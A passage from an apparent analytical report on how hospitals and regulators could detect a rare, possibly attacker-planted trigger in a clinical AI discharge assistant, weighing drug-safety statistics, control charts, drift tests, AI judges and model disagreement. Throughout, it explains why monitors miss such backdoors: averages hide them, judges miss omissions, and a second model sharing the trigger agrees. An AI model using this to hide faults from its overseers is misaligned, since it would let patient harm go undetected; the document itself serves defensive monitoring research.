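Drug-interaction statistics come closer to the problem. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* describes the omega method, which sorts reports into four groups: those that name neither drug, only drug A, only drug B, or both. It predicts how often the event should appear in the last group if each drug simply adds its own effect. Write o₀ for the odds of the event in reports with neither drug, and o_A and o_B for the odds with one drug alone. The expected odds with both are:

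o_AB = max(o₀, o_A) + max(o₀, o_B) − o₀

Suppose the event appears in 1% of reports with neither drug, 2% of those with A alone and 3% of those with B alone. The formula predicts about 4% for reports with both. If the actual share is 20%, the drugs may be interacting. The method then applies shrinkage, as the IC does, so that one or two reports don't cause an alarm.

Signal-detection statistics detect drug interactions poorly even when reports name both drugs. *Exploring the impact of design criteria for reference sets on performance evaluation* (Kontsioti, Maskell and Pirmohamed, 2023) tested three methods on 9.2 million FDA drug reports, using known interactions and controls. On a matched set of cases, the omega method had an AUC of 0.60, and the other two had 0.54 and 0.46. Grouping related event codes lowered omega's AUC to 0.54, so merging codes does not reliably fix the splitting problem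 described above.

The methods also flag different drug pairs. *Verification of the “Upward Variation in the Reporting Odds Ratio Scores”* used four of them to screen the same 3,924 pairs for a link with Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. The number of pairs flagged ranged from 637 to 2,112, depending on the method.

For the discharge assistant, the analyst needs reports that name the software and both drugs. A device report is likely to leave out the drugs, and a drug report is likely to leave out the software. If the two drugs are already known to be dangerous together, the drug report will match a warning on the label, and nobody will have reason to ask why the patient was given both. The FDA's plan to put drug and device reports on one platform doesn't solve this unless a single report names all three.

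Complete drug lists would change the odds considerably. Over five years there is a 26% chance of two or more reports about triggered failures, and this particular pair would appear by chance in only about 0.006 of the assistant's reports. But if each patient takes 11 of 1,000 drugs and doctors prescribe them all equally often, about a dozen pairs would appear in two or more of the 63 reports by coincidence. Real prescribing is uneven, so more pairs would repeat, though the analyst could set aside those that are often prescribed together anyway.

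A threshold of three reports makes sense for drugs, because confirming a side effect can take a long study, but much less sense for software that someone can test in an afternoon. A pharmacist could check a dozen suspect pairs with two test drafts each.

### When a few detailed reports are enough

Specialists sometimes recognise a side effect that the statistics miss. The VigiBase database has 31 reports of sensitivity to sunlight in people taking montelukast, an asthma drug, fewer than the 37 expected. Yet in 2009 the centre that runs the database raised a signal from 16 cases in eight countries. Montelukast was the only suspected drug in 15 of them. The problem went away in four patients after they stopped the drug, and it came back in two of those four when they took it again.

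Restarting a suspect drug can provide strong evidence of whether it caused a reaction, but it puts the patient at risk. With AI, an investigator can rerun the original input as many times as necessary without involving a patient. One report with the full input could therefore be more useful than dozens of coded reports without it. The chance of receiving at least one report in five years is 63%, compared with 8% for at least three.

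It is sensible to rerun every report, because it is hard to know which ones to choose and sixty-three cases in five years is only about one a month. If a case failed repeatedly, the investigator would have to vary the input to find out which feature triggered the failure.

### Very rare harms that passive reports did catch

Vaccine safety provides the best evidence that passive surveillance can work. RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea, went on sale in the United States in 1998. By July 1999 the national reporting system had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which one part of a baby's bowel slides into another, after about 1.5 million doses. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that doctors postpone using the vaccine, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October. Later estimates put the added risk at roughly 1 in 10,000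 vaccinated infants, the same frequency as the trigger in the running example.

In 2021, reports revealed a rare combination of blood clots and low platelets in some people who had received either of two COVID-19 vaccines. Platelets help blood clot, so having both problems at once is very unusual.

| Vaccine | People or doses | Reported cases | Usual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield, US, by July 1999 | About 1.5 million doses | 15 | Within a week in 12 cases |
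| AstraZeneca, Europe, by 4 April 2021 | About 34 million people | 222 clots in the brain or abdomen | Mostly within two weeks |
| Johnson & Johnson, US, by 12 April 2021 | More than 6.8 million doses | 6 clots in the brain | 6 to 13 days |

US regulators recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson vaccinations based on those six cases, which amounted to fewer than one per million doses. The discharge assistant produces 80 harmful drafts per million, about 90 times that rate. So rarity alone doesn't prevent passive surveillance from detecting a harm.

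Six cases were convincing because the background rate is low. Clots in the brain's veins affect very roughly 1 person in 100,000 a year, so chance would produce two or three cases among 6.8 million people in two weeks, and far fewer that also involved low platelets. *Lessons Learned on Observed-to-Expected Analysis Using Spontaneous Reports During Mass Vaccination* (2024) describes how the European Medicines Agency used this comparison, called observed-to-expected analysis, throughout the vaccination campaign. The analysis requires the number of people vaccinated, and health authorities were counting doses. For an AI system that writes drafts, the equivalent is the number of drafts it has written, and perhaps only the manufacturer knows that.

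The evidence on RotaShield was less clear. Before the vaccine, intussusception affected about 51 in 100,000 US infants each year, so chance would put about 15 cases in the week after a dose (1.5 million × 51/100,000 ÷ 52). The reports didn't exceed that number, but they were worrying because passive systems usually receive only a fraction of cases and because early results from other studies also suggested a risk. Doctors also had a reason to report cases, since the vaccine's label listed intussusception because a few cases had occurred in trials before approval.

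The short delay helped in all three cases. A parent whose baby needs emergency surgery days after a vaccination will probably mention the vaccine, and a doctor can easily look up the date. Few patients know that an AI system drafted their discharge order.

Some AI failures would share these advantages. Suppose the trigger made the assistant order methotrexate, a drug for arthritis, every day instead of once a week. Patients could develop mouth ulcers and dangerously low blood counts within days or weeks. A doctor who saw this would ask about the dose, find the order and perhaps ask who or what wrote it. Three such cases at different hospitals might be enough to expose the fault. A radiotherapy system that aimed at the wrong place could also cause injuries, in this case burns, that are hard to explain any other way.

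Drug regulators already handle events like these separately. The European Medicines Agency has a list of designated medical events, which are usually caused by medicines, and asks its assessors to review every report of one, regardless of the statistics. A similar list for clinical AI could include tenfold overdoses, treatment of the wrong body part and orders for the wrong patient. Investigators could then start after one report instead of waiting for a third.

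Most missed diagnoses and omitted drugs have none of these advantages. If the assistant leaves out a blood thinner, the resulting strokes may come months later, in patients who were already at high risk of stroke. A cancer that an AI system misses on a scan may take years to appear, and the hospital may have replaced the software by then. An attacker who planted a trigger could choose this kind of harm.

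## Would routine performance monitoring notice?

Active surveillance can find a problem that nobody suspects. But most of its methods compare averages, and a rare trigger barely changes an average.

### Comparing patients across products

One method compares patients who received a product with similar patients who received an alternative. Resnic, Majithia and colleagues (2017), in *Registry-Based Prospective, Active Surveillance of Medical-Device Safety*, used it to study Mynx, a device that seals the puncture in the groin artery after a heart procedure. Mynx already had a suspected link to complications. Using a national registry that recorded which sealing device each patient had received, they matched Mynx patients with similar patients who had received other devices. They compared the two groups' rates of complications, such as bleeding at the puncture site, and repeated the comparison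 as more patients entered the registry.

A study of 73,124 patients who received the Mynx vascular-closure device from January 2011 to September 2013 found a significantly higher risk of complications with Mynx, according to ACC's *NCDR Study Looks at Safety of Vascular-Closure Device* (2017). Resnic and colleagues report that the study's first alerts came within 12 months of monitoring. NEJM Journal Watch described the absolute differences in risk as small, so a cardiologist who saw only their own patients would probably not have noticed them.

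Repeated comparisons need statistics that account for the added chances of a false alarm. An analyst who tests a harmless device on each month's new patients, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time, has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm in a year. If the analyst instead tests all the data collected so far each month, the chance is lower because the data overlap, but it is still roughly 20%. A sequential test sets a stricter threshold for each comparison so that the total risk stays at 5%. The simplest version divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which allows about 0.4% for each of 12.

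An analyst could compare patients whose discharge orders the AI assistant drafted with patients whose doctors wrote the orders. In the running example, triggered failures cause recognisable harm to 10 patients a year. If 2% of discharged patients suffer harm from their medicines anyway (another invented number), that makes 20,000 cases among a million patients. Chance alone moves that total by about 140, so nobody would notice 10 more. If the harm were one that otherwise affects one patient in a million, 10 extra cases would stand out, as the unusual clots after COVID-19 vaccination did.

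### What Sentinel has achieved for drugs

The FDA's active surveillance system for drugs, Sentinel, runs mainly on insurance claims. In April 2024 it covered 128.7 million people whose insurers were still adding data, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025). Each insurer keeps its own records. Sentinel sends every insurer the same analysis program and combines the summary results.

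The FDA has completed 784 Sentinel analyses since 2016, which contributed to 12 labelling changes and one product withdrawal, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). Many analyses were useful because they were reassuring. In 17 studies from 2022 to 2024, the agency concluded it didn't need to act.

Most of these studies began with a specific concern. One began after the FDA found a published report of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with a beta-blocker. The agency used Sentinel to measure how often doctors prescribed such drugs to children and how often low blood sugar followed. Together with other evidence, the results led to new warnings for the whole class of drugs. A similar approach could work for triggered failures, with investigators using one detailed case to identify a suspected trigger and a large database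 to measure the risk.

Sentinel can also search for harms that nobody has specified in advance. Its TreeScan software arranges diagnoses in a tree, from broad groups down to specific conditions, and tests every branch for an excess among people who take a drug. The FDA had used it on eight products by December 2025. As of the September 2025 assessment, two alerts had seemed worth investigating, and the agency closed both before a full evaluation. The results mostly matched what clinical trials had already shown. The drugs may have had no hidden harms to find, so these results don't show that the search is insensitive.

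TreeScan searches many outcomes among everyone who takes one drug. To find a trigger, an analyst would also have to search many kinds of patients or inputs. The next section discusses that search.

Insurance claims also lack clinical detail. Slides from the Sentinel System (2024) cite a review in which the FDA judged the system insufficient to study 197 of 330 safety concerns from 2016 to 2021, often for this reason. A claim might show that a patient collected two dangerous drugs and was later admitted with bleeding, but not that software had drafted the order.

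### The slower network for devices

The equivalent network for devices has produced much less. Its coordinating centre, NESTcc, planned to start with duodenoscopes, tubes for looking into the small intestine, and devices for removing gallbladders. According to GAO, the FDA chose duodenoscopes because of known infections, and the gallbladder devices because health records and claims were more likely to capture their use. The plan required data from at least two organisations. NESTcc began approaching 14 organisations in February 2024, and one had agreed by April.

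The target date for monitoring both devices was December 2024. NESTcc's *Active Surveillance Update* (2024), dated 5 December, still described the monitoring as planned, and was still the newest update on the network's surveillance page in July 2026. Recent announcements listed by MDIC, the public-private partnership that set up NESTcc, are about data-quality tools and research methods. Some monitoring may have begun without an announcement, but no results are public.

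Money is part of the problem. The FDA told GAO that the system would cost about $8 million a year, of which it planned to supply $5 million. It asked Congress for another $3 million for 2024 and didn't get it. Fees from drug companies help pay for Sentinel, but device companies have resisted a similar arrangement. In talks about the next round of device fees, industry agreed to fund work on real-world evidence only if the money went to premarket submissions, according to FDA minutes. The National Center for Health Research, a nonprofit group, objected that almost all such evidence comes from devices already on the market.

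Even a well-funded network might not help much with AI. GAO describes pilot projects that took far longer, or couldn't find enough patients, when health records lacked codes for the devices. Federal certification rules require health-record software to have a field for these codes only for implants, so they don't require one for AI systems.

### Why averages hide a trigger

Hospitals and manufacturers can monitor an AI system's accuracy directly instead of waiting for patients to be harmed. There are no standard tools or datasets for this yet, according to the University of Maryland's *New UMD-FDA Collaboration to Advance Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. But the basic procedure is simple. Experts label a random sample of outputs, and an analyst checks whether the error rate has risen.

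For the discharge assistant, the trigger raises the error rate from 0.500% to 0.508%. Suppose the analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting this rise and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm. If p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one, the number of labelled drafts needed is:

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

n = [(0.1160 + 0.0598) ÷ 0.00008]² ≈ 4.8 million

The constant 1.645 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.842 from the 80% power. They add up to about 2.5, so the extra errors must reach that multiple of the standard deviation in the error total. The assistant writes a million drafts a year. In one year the trigger adds 80 errors, but the yearly total has a standard deviation of about 71 from chance alone. The extra errors grow faster than the chance variation and reach the required multiple after 4.8 years, if every draft is checked. By then the trigger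 has caused nearly 400 harmful drafts.

Labelling every draft for one year would give about a 31% chance of detection. Labelling 5,000 drafts would give about a 6% chance, barely above the false-alarm rate.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the old error rate exactly. If the analyst has to estimate it from an earlier sample, each sample needs about 9.7 million drafts.

A sequential test lets the analyst check the results at any time, but it isn't much faster. One version starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.016 after each wrong draft and by about 0.99992 after each correct one. Each factor is the probability of that result with the trigger divided by its probability without the trigger. If the error rate is still 0.5%, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the analyst checks. With the trigger present, the score takes about 4.7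 million drafts on average to reach 20.

All these methods work well for a broad problem, such as a doubling of the error rate:

| Method | Labelled drafts if errors double to 1% | Labelled drafts for the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| One test against a known error rate | About 1,600 | 4.8 million |
| One test against an estimated error rate | About 3,700 before and after | 9.7 million before and after |
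| Sequential test, on average | About 1,500 | 4.7 million |

In practice, even 4.8 million labels might not be enough to detect the trigger's effect, because the background error rate would have to stay almost constant for five years. If an unusually bad flu season brought in sicker patients and raised the rate from 0.50% to 0.52%, that increase would be more than twice the trigger's effect. A slight change in how strictly reviewers label drafts could shift the rate as much.

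### Control charts

Many quality-control teams plot the error rate on a chart and investigate when it crosses a line. A Shewhart chart, the simplest kind, usually puts the line three standard deviations from the normal level. If reviewers labelled all the assistant's drafts, they would find about 417 errors in a typical month, and the line would be at about 478. The trigger adds fewer than 7 errors a month. The first alarm would come after about 18 years on average, compared with about 50 years for a false alarm without the trigger.

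A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart is better at finding small, lasting changes because it carries evidence forward from month to month:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ₀ − k)

Here xₜ is the number of errors this month, μ₀ is the normal number, and k is an allowance, often half the increase the analyst wants to detect. With k at 3.3 errors, the sum tends to fall back towards zero if nothing has changed, but it climbs by about 3.3 a month if the trigger is present. If the analyst sets the alarm line so that false alarms are as rare as on the Shewhart chart, this chart would detect the trigger in about four years on average. That is a big improvement, but the chart still requires a label for every draft.

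A third kind, the exponentially weighted moving average, combines all past months but gives recent ones more weight. It suits gradual changes, whereas the trigger's effect is small and constant.

### Do better statistical tests help?

Few products seem to have a plan for monitoring. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review which found that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some companies may have had plans they didn't publish.

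Dolin and colleagues describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive. They want formal tests with known error rates instead, so that a hospital knows how often to expect false alarms and missed problems. An analyst would first test whether the data have changed, then test whether performance has fallen, and finally look for the patients most affected. They exclude generative AI, and therefore the discharge assistant, but the logic of the tests still applies to it.

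Their basic performance test compares accuracy before deployment, M₀, with accuracy afterwards, M₁. It raises an alarm only if the data show that the fall exceeds a tolerance, τ:

M₀ − M₁ > τ

A tolerance is sensible because it avoids withdrawing a product over a trivial change. But if the hospital sets it at 0.1 percentage points, the trigger's effect of lowering accuracy by 0.008 points falls within it, and more data would only strengthen the evidence that the change is acceptable. If the trigger was present from the start and the earlier sample came from the same mix of patients, accuracy hasn't fallen at all. Testing against a fixed minimum accuracy avoids this problem, but the assistant would still pass with an accuracy of 99.49%.

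Another proposed test is more promising. It looks for changes in the relationship between patients' features and whether the AI was right, so it can detect a failure in one group even if overall accuracy stays the same. For a common group, such as patients with kidney disease, this could be a real improvement on tracking average accuracy. But if the trigger is rare, the labelled sample may contain no relevant cases, just as a premarket test may not, and no analysis can make up for that.

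Dolin and colleagues acknowledge that such tests need larger samples and can lose power when there are many features. Their search for affected groups also sets a minimum group size. If the minimum were 100 labelled drafts, the group with the trigger would reach it only after about a million drafts had been labelled.

One suggestion for reducing the number of labels needed is to label the most informative cases, such as those where the model is least certain. This should help with ordinary hard cases but may not help with a planted trigger, because an attacker can train a model to give the wrong answer with high confidence.

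### Testing for drift without labels

Drift tests don't need labels because they compare the model's inputs or outputs. A common one, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, takes one feature, such as age or a lab value, and finds the largest gap between its cumulative distributions in two samples. With n cases in each sample, the gap must exceed about 1.36 × √(2/n) to raise an alarm at the 5% level.

Suppose a new drug comes into use and the dangerous combination begins to appear, in 1 draft in 10,000. Those drafts can't move the distribution of any feature by more than 0.0001. A gap that small would reach the alarm threshold only if each sample contained about 370 million drafts, or 370 years of use. Some tests are more sensitive to rare values, and a count of this pair would show the change immediately. But new pairs of drugs appear all the time, and a new pair is not in itself a fault.

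If a software update breaks how the assistant handles a drug pair that doctors have always prescribed, the inputs don't change, so a test of the inputs can't detect the failure. A test of the outputs would have a small change to detect, since the update would alter about 80 drafts in a million.

Drift tests are more useful when the trigger appears in many cases at once. If a hospital installs a new scanner and all its images look different, a test on that hospital's images would probably detect the change within days. Engineers would then have a reason to check whether the AI was making mistakes, which the test alone wouldn't show.

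### Waiting for the right answer

Labeling takes a lot of work even when experts can label each case immediately. At five minutes a draft, pharmacists would need 400,000 hours to label 4.8 million drafts, or about 200 people working full time for a year.

Dolin and colleagues mention several cheaper substitutes, including billing codes, lab results and early outcomes, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. For the discharge assistant, the obvious substitute is whether a clinician corrected the draft. But if clinicians miss half of all errors, the trigger raises the correction rate only from 0.250% to 0.254%, and the analyst needs about 9.7 million drafts instead of 4.8 million to detect the effect. The number would be higher still if the calculation included the many edits that clinicians make for style.

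Other labels come late or never. If an AI system flags a possible cancer on a scan, the patient is likely to have a biopsy soon, which provides a label. A patient the system clears usually has no further test, so the hospital knows much more about false alarms than about missed cancers.

If labels took a year to arrive, the discharge assistant would produce 80 triggered failures before the first label, and the manufacturer might have updated the software several times by then.

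### When a prediction changes the outcome

Some labels are wrong because clinicians acted on the AI's prediction. Suppose an algorithm correctly gives each of 1,000 patients a 40% risk of being readmitted to hospital. Nurses then phone all of them, which halves the risk, so 200 patients come back instead of 400. The algorithm now appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. Researchers call this effect performativity. A monitoring system that ignored it could raise an alarm because the algorithm had helped prevent readmissions.

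The effect can also hide a real failure. For example, a rare lab value might make an algorithm wrongly predict that a patient in intensive care will almost certainly die. If doctors withdraw treatment because of the prediction and the patient dies as a result, the case counts as correct and the failure raises the algorithm's measured accuracy.

One solution is to compare only patients in similar circumstances. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) distinguishes marginal performance, the average over all patients, from conditional performance, which is measured among patients with given characteristics. Marginal performance changes whenever clinicians treat more of the high-risk patients. But among untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40%, about 40% should still be readmitted, even though there are fewer patients in this group.

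This works only under certain assumptions. One is that the records contain everything relevant that influenced the choice of treatment. If nurses also phone patients who look frail, and nobody records frailty, the patients they don't phone will be healthier than they appear from their records.

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, simulated six ways of monitoring a readmission algorithm, each pairing one of three performance measures with one of two data sources. The choice of procedure mattered, and they argue that it has consequences for how people design and document monitoring systems. A hospital may also want to know whether its algorithm's predictions are changing outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test that uses interventions to detect this, and outlines how to use it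 in monitoring.

A hospital could measure the effect most directly by hiding the algorithm's predictions for a random group of patients. This may be unethical if the predictions help, so the group would have to be small. A group of 1% of a million patients would include only about one patient with a trigger that occurs in 1 case in 10,000. Conditional comparisons have a similar weakness because each restriction leaves fewer patients.

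The discharge assistant can avoid most of this problem because pharmacists can judge its drafts directly. But the hospital would need to keep the original drafts. If it stored only the final orders, every mistake a clinician corrected would look like a success for the AI.

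## What monitoring could find an unknown trigger?

A rare trigger barely changes an average, so a hospital or manufacturer that wants to find one has to look at individual drafts or small groups of them. It can also test the software instead of waiting for the trigger to turn up.

### Expert review

The simplest design is for pharmacists to read a random sample of drafts. If they read 12,000 a year at five minutes each, the work takes 1,000 hours. On average, the sample would contain about 60 ordinary errors and one triggered failure (12,000 × 0.00008 = 0.96). It would have a 62% chance of containing at least one triggered failure and a 25% chance of containing two or more.

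Physicians reviewed a larger share in the pilot study *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, evaluating 356 of 7,545 notes drafted by an AI scribe, or 4.7%. At that rate, pharmacists would read 47,000 of the discharge assistant's drafts a year, including nearly four triggered failures.

Reviewers also miss errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the errors researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. If pharmacists did no better, those reading 12,000 drafts a year would catch a triggered failure every three or four years.

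A risk score can direct reviewers to the drafts most likely to be wrong. If a score placed half of all triggered failures in the top 1% of drafts, those 10,000 drafts would contain 40 triggered failures, compared with an average of 0.8 in a random 10,000.

Real scores may fall well short of that fifty-fold gain. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a language model identified which course of treatment each patient was on, and clinicians corrected its mistakes. To reduce the remaining error rate to 5%, clinicians had to review 81.9% of cases in random order, 62.2% when they started with the model's least confident cases, and 44.6% when they used a specially calibrated score. That score gave low confidence to patients with rare or disputed treatment changes, so it might help with some rare triggers.

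A score for an unknown trigger is hard to design. Scoring drafts by the rarity of their drug pairs would not single out the dangerous pair, because it appears about as often as the average pair. A million drafts with 55 drug pairs each contain 55 million pairs, so each of the 499,500 possible pairs appears 110 times a year on average, and the dangerous pair appears 100 times. If a score is unrelated to the trigger, the top 1% of drafts will contain 0.8 triggered failures on average, the same as a random sample of that size.

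Some random review therefore has to continue. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, recommend random review of cases that automated screening has not flagged, to estimate how many problems the screening misses. A random sample of 2,000 drafts a year would give a rough estimate for ordinary errors, but it would have only about a 15% chance of including a triggered failure.

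### AI judges

An AI judge is a model that grades another system's output against written criteria. It can read all million drafts, so finding the trigger no longer depends on which drafts a sample includes.

*Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model that screened 95,582 radiology reports from a Chinese hospital. The model flagged 99% of the reports that contained errors, and 90% of its flags were correct, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.5%. A judge with the same detection and false-alarm rates on the discharge assistant would flag about 10,000 drafts a year. Half would contain real errors, including 79 of the 80 triggered failures. Pharmacists could read all 10,000 in less time than the random review of 12,000 drafts takes.

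However, Wang and colleagues counted only errors that a reader could find in the text alone, such as a report that describes a fracture and then concludes there isn't one. The model was not given the scans, so it could not have caught a report that was consistent but wrong. The choice of model also matters. Two older models failed at a similar task in *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026).

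Unlike a dangerous drug pair, a missing drug is not visible in the draft. Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs on pairs of clinical notes, one correct and one with a single error. When the error was something added or altered, the judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time. For omissions, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would achieve 50%. Rewording the instructions and taking several votes did not make the judges usable on single notes.

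The judge performed better when it first listed the facts in the doctor-patient conversation, then checked the note for each one. One version of this method caught 24.6% of omissions and falsely flagged 2.7% of complete notes. Another caught 36.9% and falsely flagged 6.2%. If the trigger made the discharge assistant leave out a blood thinner, a judge that performed like the first version would flag about 20 triggered failures a year and raise some 27,000 false alarms. About one flag in 1,400 would be a triggered failure, roughly nine times the rate in random review.

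Overall agreement with clinicians can hide such weaknesses. A judge that passed all of the assistant's drafts would agree with a perfect pharmacist 99.5% of the time, because only 0.5% of drafts are harmful. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an evaluation of a pediatric decision-support system in which judges asked for a pass-or-fail verdict passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

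Abou Mrad and colleagues are mainly concerned that developers also use judges to choose between versions of a product. Suppose the assistant's manufacturer tries 20 versions and releases the one the judge flags least often. The manufacturer will tend to reject versions whose failures the judge can detect, so the remaining failures will tend to be ones the judge misses. The same judge would then be a poor choice for monitoring the product after release.

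Clinicians therefore need to keep checking fresh cases, including ones the judge has passed. Rescoring a fixed set of old cases can show that the judge has changed, but not whether it still works on current patients. Small changes to the judge can have large effects. In one audit of AI scribes, a new instruction to the judge raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

Most evidence on medical LLM judges comes from archived cases, according to the review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026). The review suggests first running the judges on live cases without showing clinicians the results.

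A much larger test is under way. The FDA has awarded Cognita Imaging $1.29 million to build a jury of several language models that will grade human-written and AI-written radiology reports from about a million exams (Pennic, 2026, *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation*). Radiologists will examine the cases with large discrepancies and try to establish whether the drafting model or the jury was at fault. A million exams would include about 100 with a condition as rare as the running example's trigger, whereas a typical study with human readers covers a few hundred exams and would probably include none. The 18-month contract began in June 2026, so full results are unlikely before late 2027.

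A jury of models reduces the effect of any one model's errors but can't correct errors that all its members share. In the children's medicine evaluation, the model judges agreed with each other more than with physicians, and panels did no better than the best single judge. If radiologists see only the cases where the jury disagrees, they won't see the cases where every model makes the same mistake.

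### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to have a second model do the same task and compare the answers. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) trained five models to detect bleeding in the brain and ran them alongside an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 CT scans. The product was wrong on 592 scans. At least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of those (77%), but all five made the same mistake on the other 138.

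The models also disagreed with the product on 848 scans where it was right, so a radiologist who checked every disagreement would have to review 45% of all scans. Fang and colleagues used stricter thresholds to reduce this burden.

The errors that all the models shared mostly involved very faint bleeds or features that look like bleeding, which are hard for any model. A triggered failure may instead come from a quirk of one model's training and occur on a case that is easy for other models, so disagreement between models should be especially good at exposing it. *SpecGuard* (2026) tests a comparison of this kind on planted triggers and identifies the main exception, which is that the disagreement can disappear if the second model has learned the same trigger.

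Models from different companies can also share accidental errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two companies all got 6 of 46 difficult questions wrong.

A majority vote can discard useful information. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. So in about nine-tenths of the cases where the majority was wrong, at least one model had the right answer. A monitoring system that recorded dissenting answers would have had a clue to the error in those cases.

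Following up every disagreement can take a lot of work. In *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, AI results differed from the radiologist's report on 546 of 650 scans. A specialist reviewed the differences and sided with the original report in all but two. Agreement between models can also be misleading. For collapsed lung, the three models in *CheXthought* (2026) disagreed with each other on 20.9% of chest X-rays but with human readers on 34.0%.

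Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing a product with its own earlier versions and with other vendors' models, though nobody has validated this approach. After an update, comparison with an older version could reveal a trigger the update introduced, because the older version would still write a safe order for the same patient. This comparison would miss a trigger present since the first release, because both versions would make the same mistake.

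Mistakes that clinicians and the AI share also matter, because nobody will correct them. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that clinicians record their own answers before seeing the AI's, so that a hospital can count shared mistakes. In its example, the clinician is wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide on 0.71%. Even if the errors were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would confirm this to the proposed standard only 3% of the time, and an audit of 20,000 cases 60% of the time. Measuring the overlap for one rare trigger would take far more cases.

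### Searching for groups with excess errors

Grouping drafts by their contents can reveal failures that are too rare to stand out in the average. Among drafts with the dangerous drug pair, 80% are harmful, compared with 0.5% of other drafts. An analyst who doesn't know which pair to look at can have a computer search all 499,500 pairs. But some harmless pairs will appear in several harmful drafts by coincidence.

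The table shows this multiple-testing problem for randomly chosen drafts that pharmacists have labelled. The middle column is the number of drafts needed for an 80% chance that the dangerous pair appears in the required number of bad drafts. This again assumes that each patient takes 11 of 1,000 equally common drugs.

| Bad drafts required | Labelled drafts needed | Other pairs that qualify by chance |
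|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 5,500 |
| 2 | 37,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 54,000 | 2 |
| 4 | 69,000 | 0.04 |

An analyst who wants less than a 5% chance of any false alarm would need four bad drafts, and therefore 69,000 labels. That is about three people's full-time work, but a test of the average error rate would need 4.8 million labels. If the analyst can test the software, two bad drafts are enough. Checking each of about 100 suspect pairs with two test drafts would save 32,000 labels.

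Searching for combinations of three drugs adds less work than one might expect from the 166 million possibilities, because only combinations that appear in bad drafts matter. With 37,000 labelled drafts, only about three combinations would appear in two bad drafts by chance. In practice there would be more, because doctors prescribe many drugs together.

Labels that take less effort to collect, such as clinicians' edits, can also work. Suppose clinicians correct half of the harmful drafts and edit 20% of all remaining drafts for style. In a year they would edit about 52 of the 100 drafts with the dangerous pair, compared with 20 for a typical pair of the same frequency. Chance would almost never produce such a large gap, even among half a million pairs. Disagreements between models could also serve as labels.

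Images may have no list of features to search. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) tested algorithms that find groups of images on their own, and reports that they exposed performance gaps in artificial and real medical data. It also examines whether each group makes sense to a person, which matters for finding a trigger because a tester can't do much with scans that have nothing recognisable in common.

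*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) warns that a search for groups with high error rates needs a separate step to confirm its findings. An analyst who picks the worst of thousands of groups and then measures its error rate on the same cases will nearly always find a high rate. For software, a tester can confirm the finding on new cases the same day.

A search can still miss the trigger if it covers the wrong features, such as drug lists when the trigger is a phrase.

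### Changed cases and scheduled tests

A changed-case test reruns a real case with one feature altered and compares the outputs. It doesn't require a known right answer, because a large difference is suspicious if the change should not have mattered. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (2026), a model answered questions about patients' records. Rewording a question without changing its meaning affected whether the answer was right in 38 of 1,664 pairs (2.3%). *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026) argues that such testing should be routine after deployment, since biased answers don't always look like errors.

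For the discharge assistant, a tester could rerun real cases with one drug removed at a time. The rest of the order should usually change little. If the dangerous pair is present, removing either drug would turn a harmful draft into a safe one. Testing a tenth of the year's drafts this way would take 1.1 million reruns and cover about ten patients with the pair. One drug can affect the right dose of another, so some changes would be legitimate, and a pharmacist would have to review the largest differences. The test would miss any trigger that stays in place when a single drug is removed.

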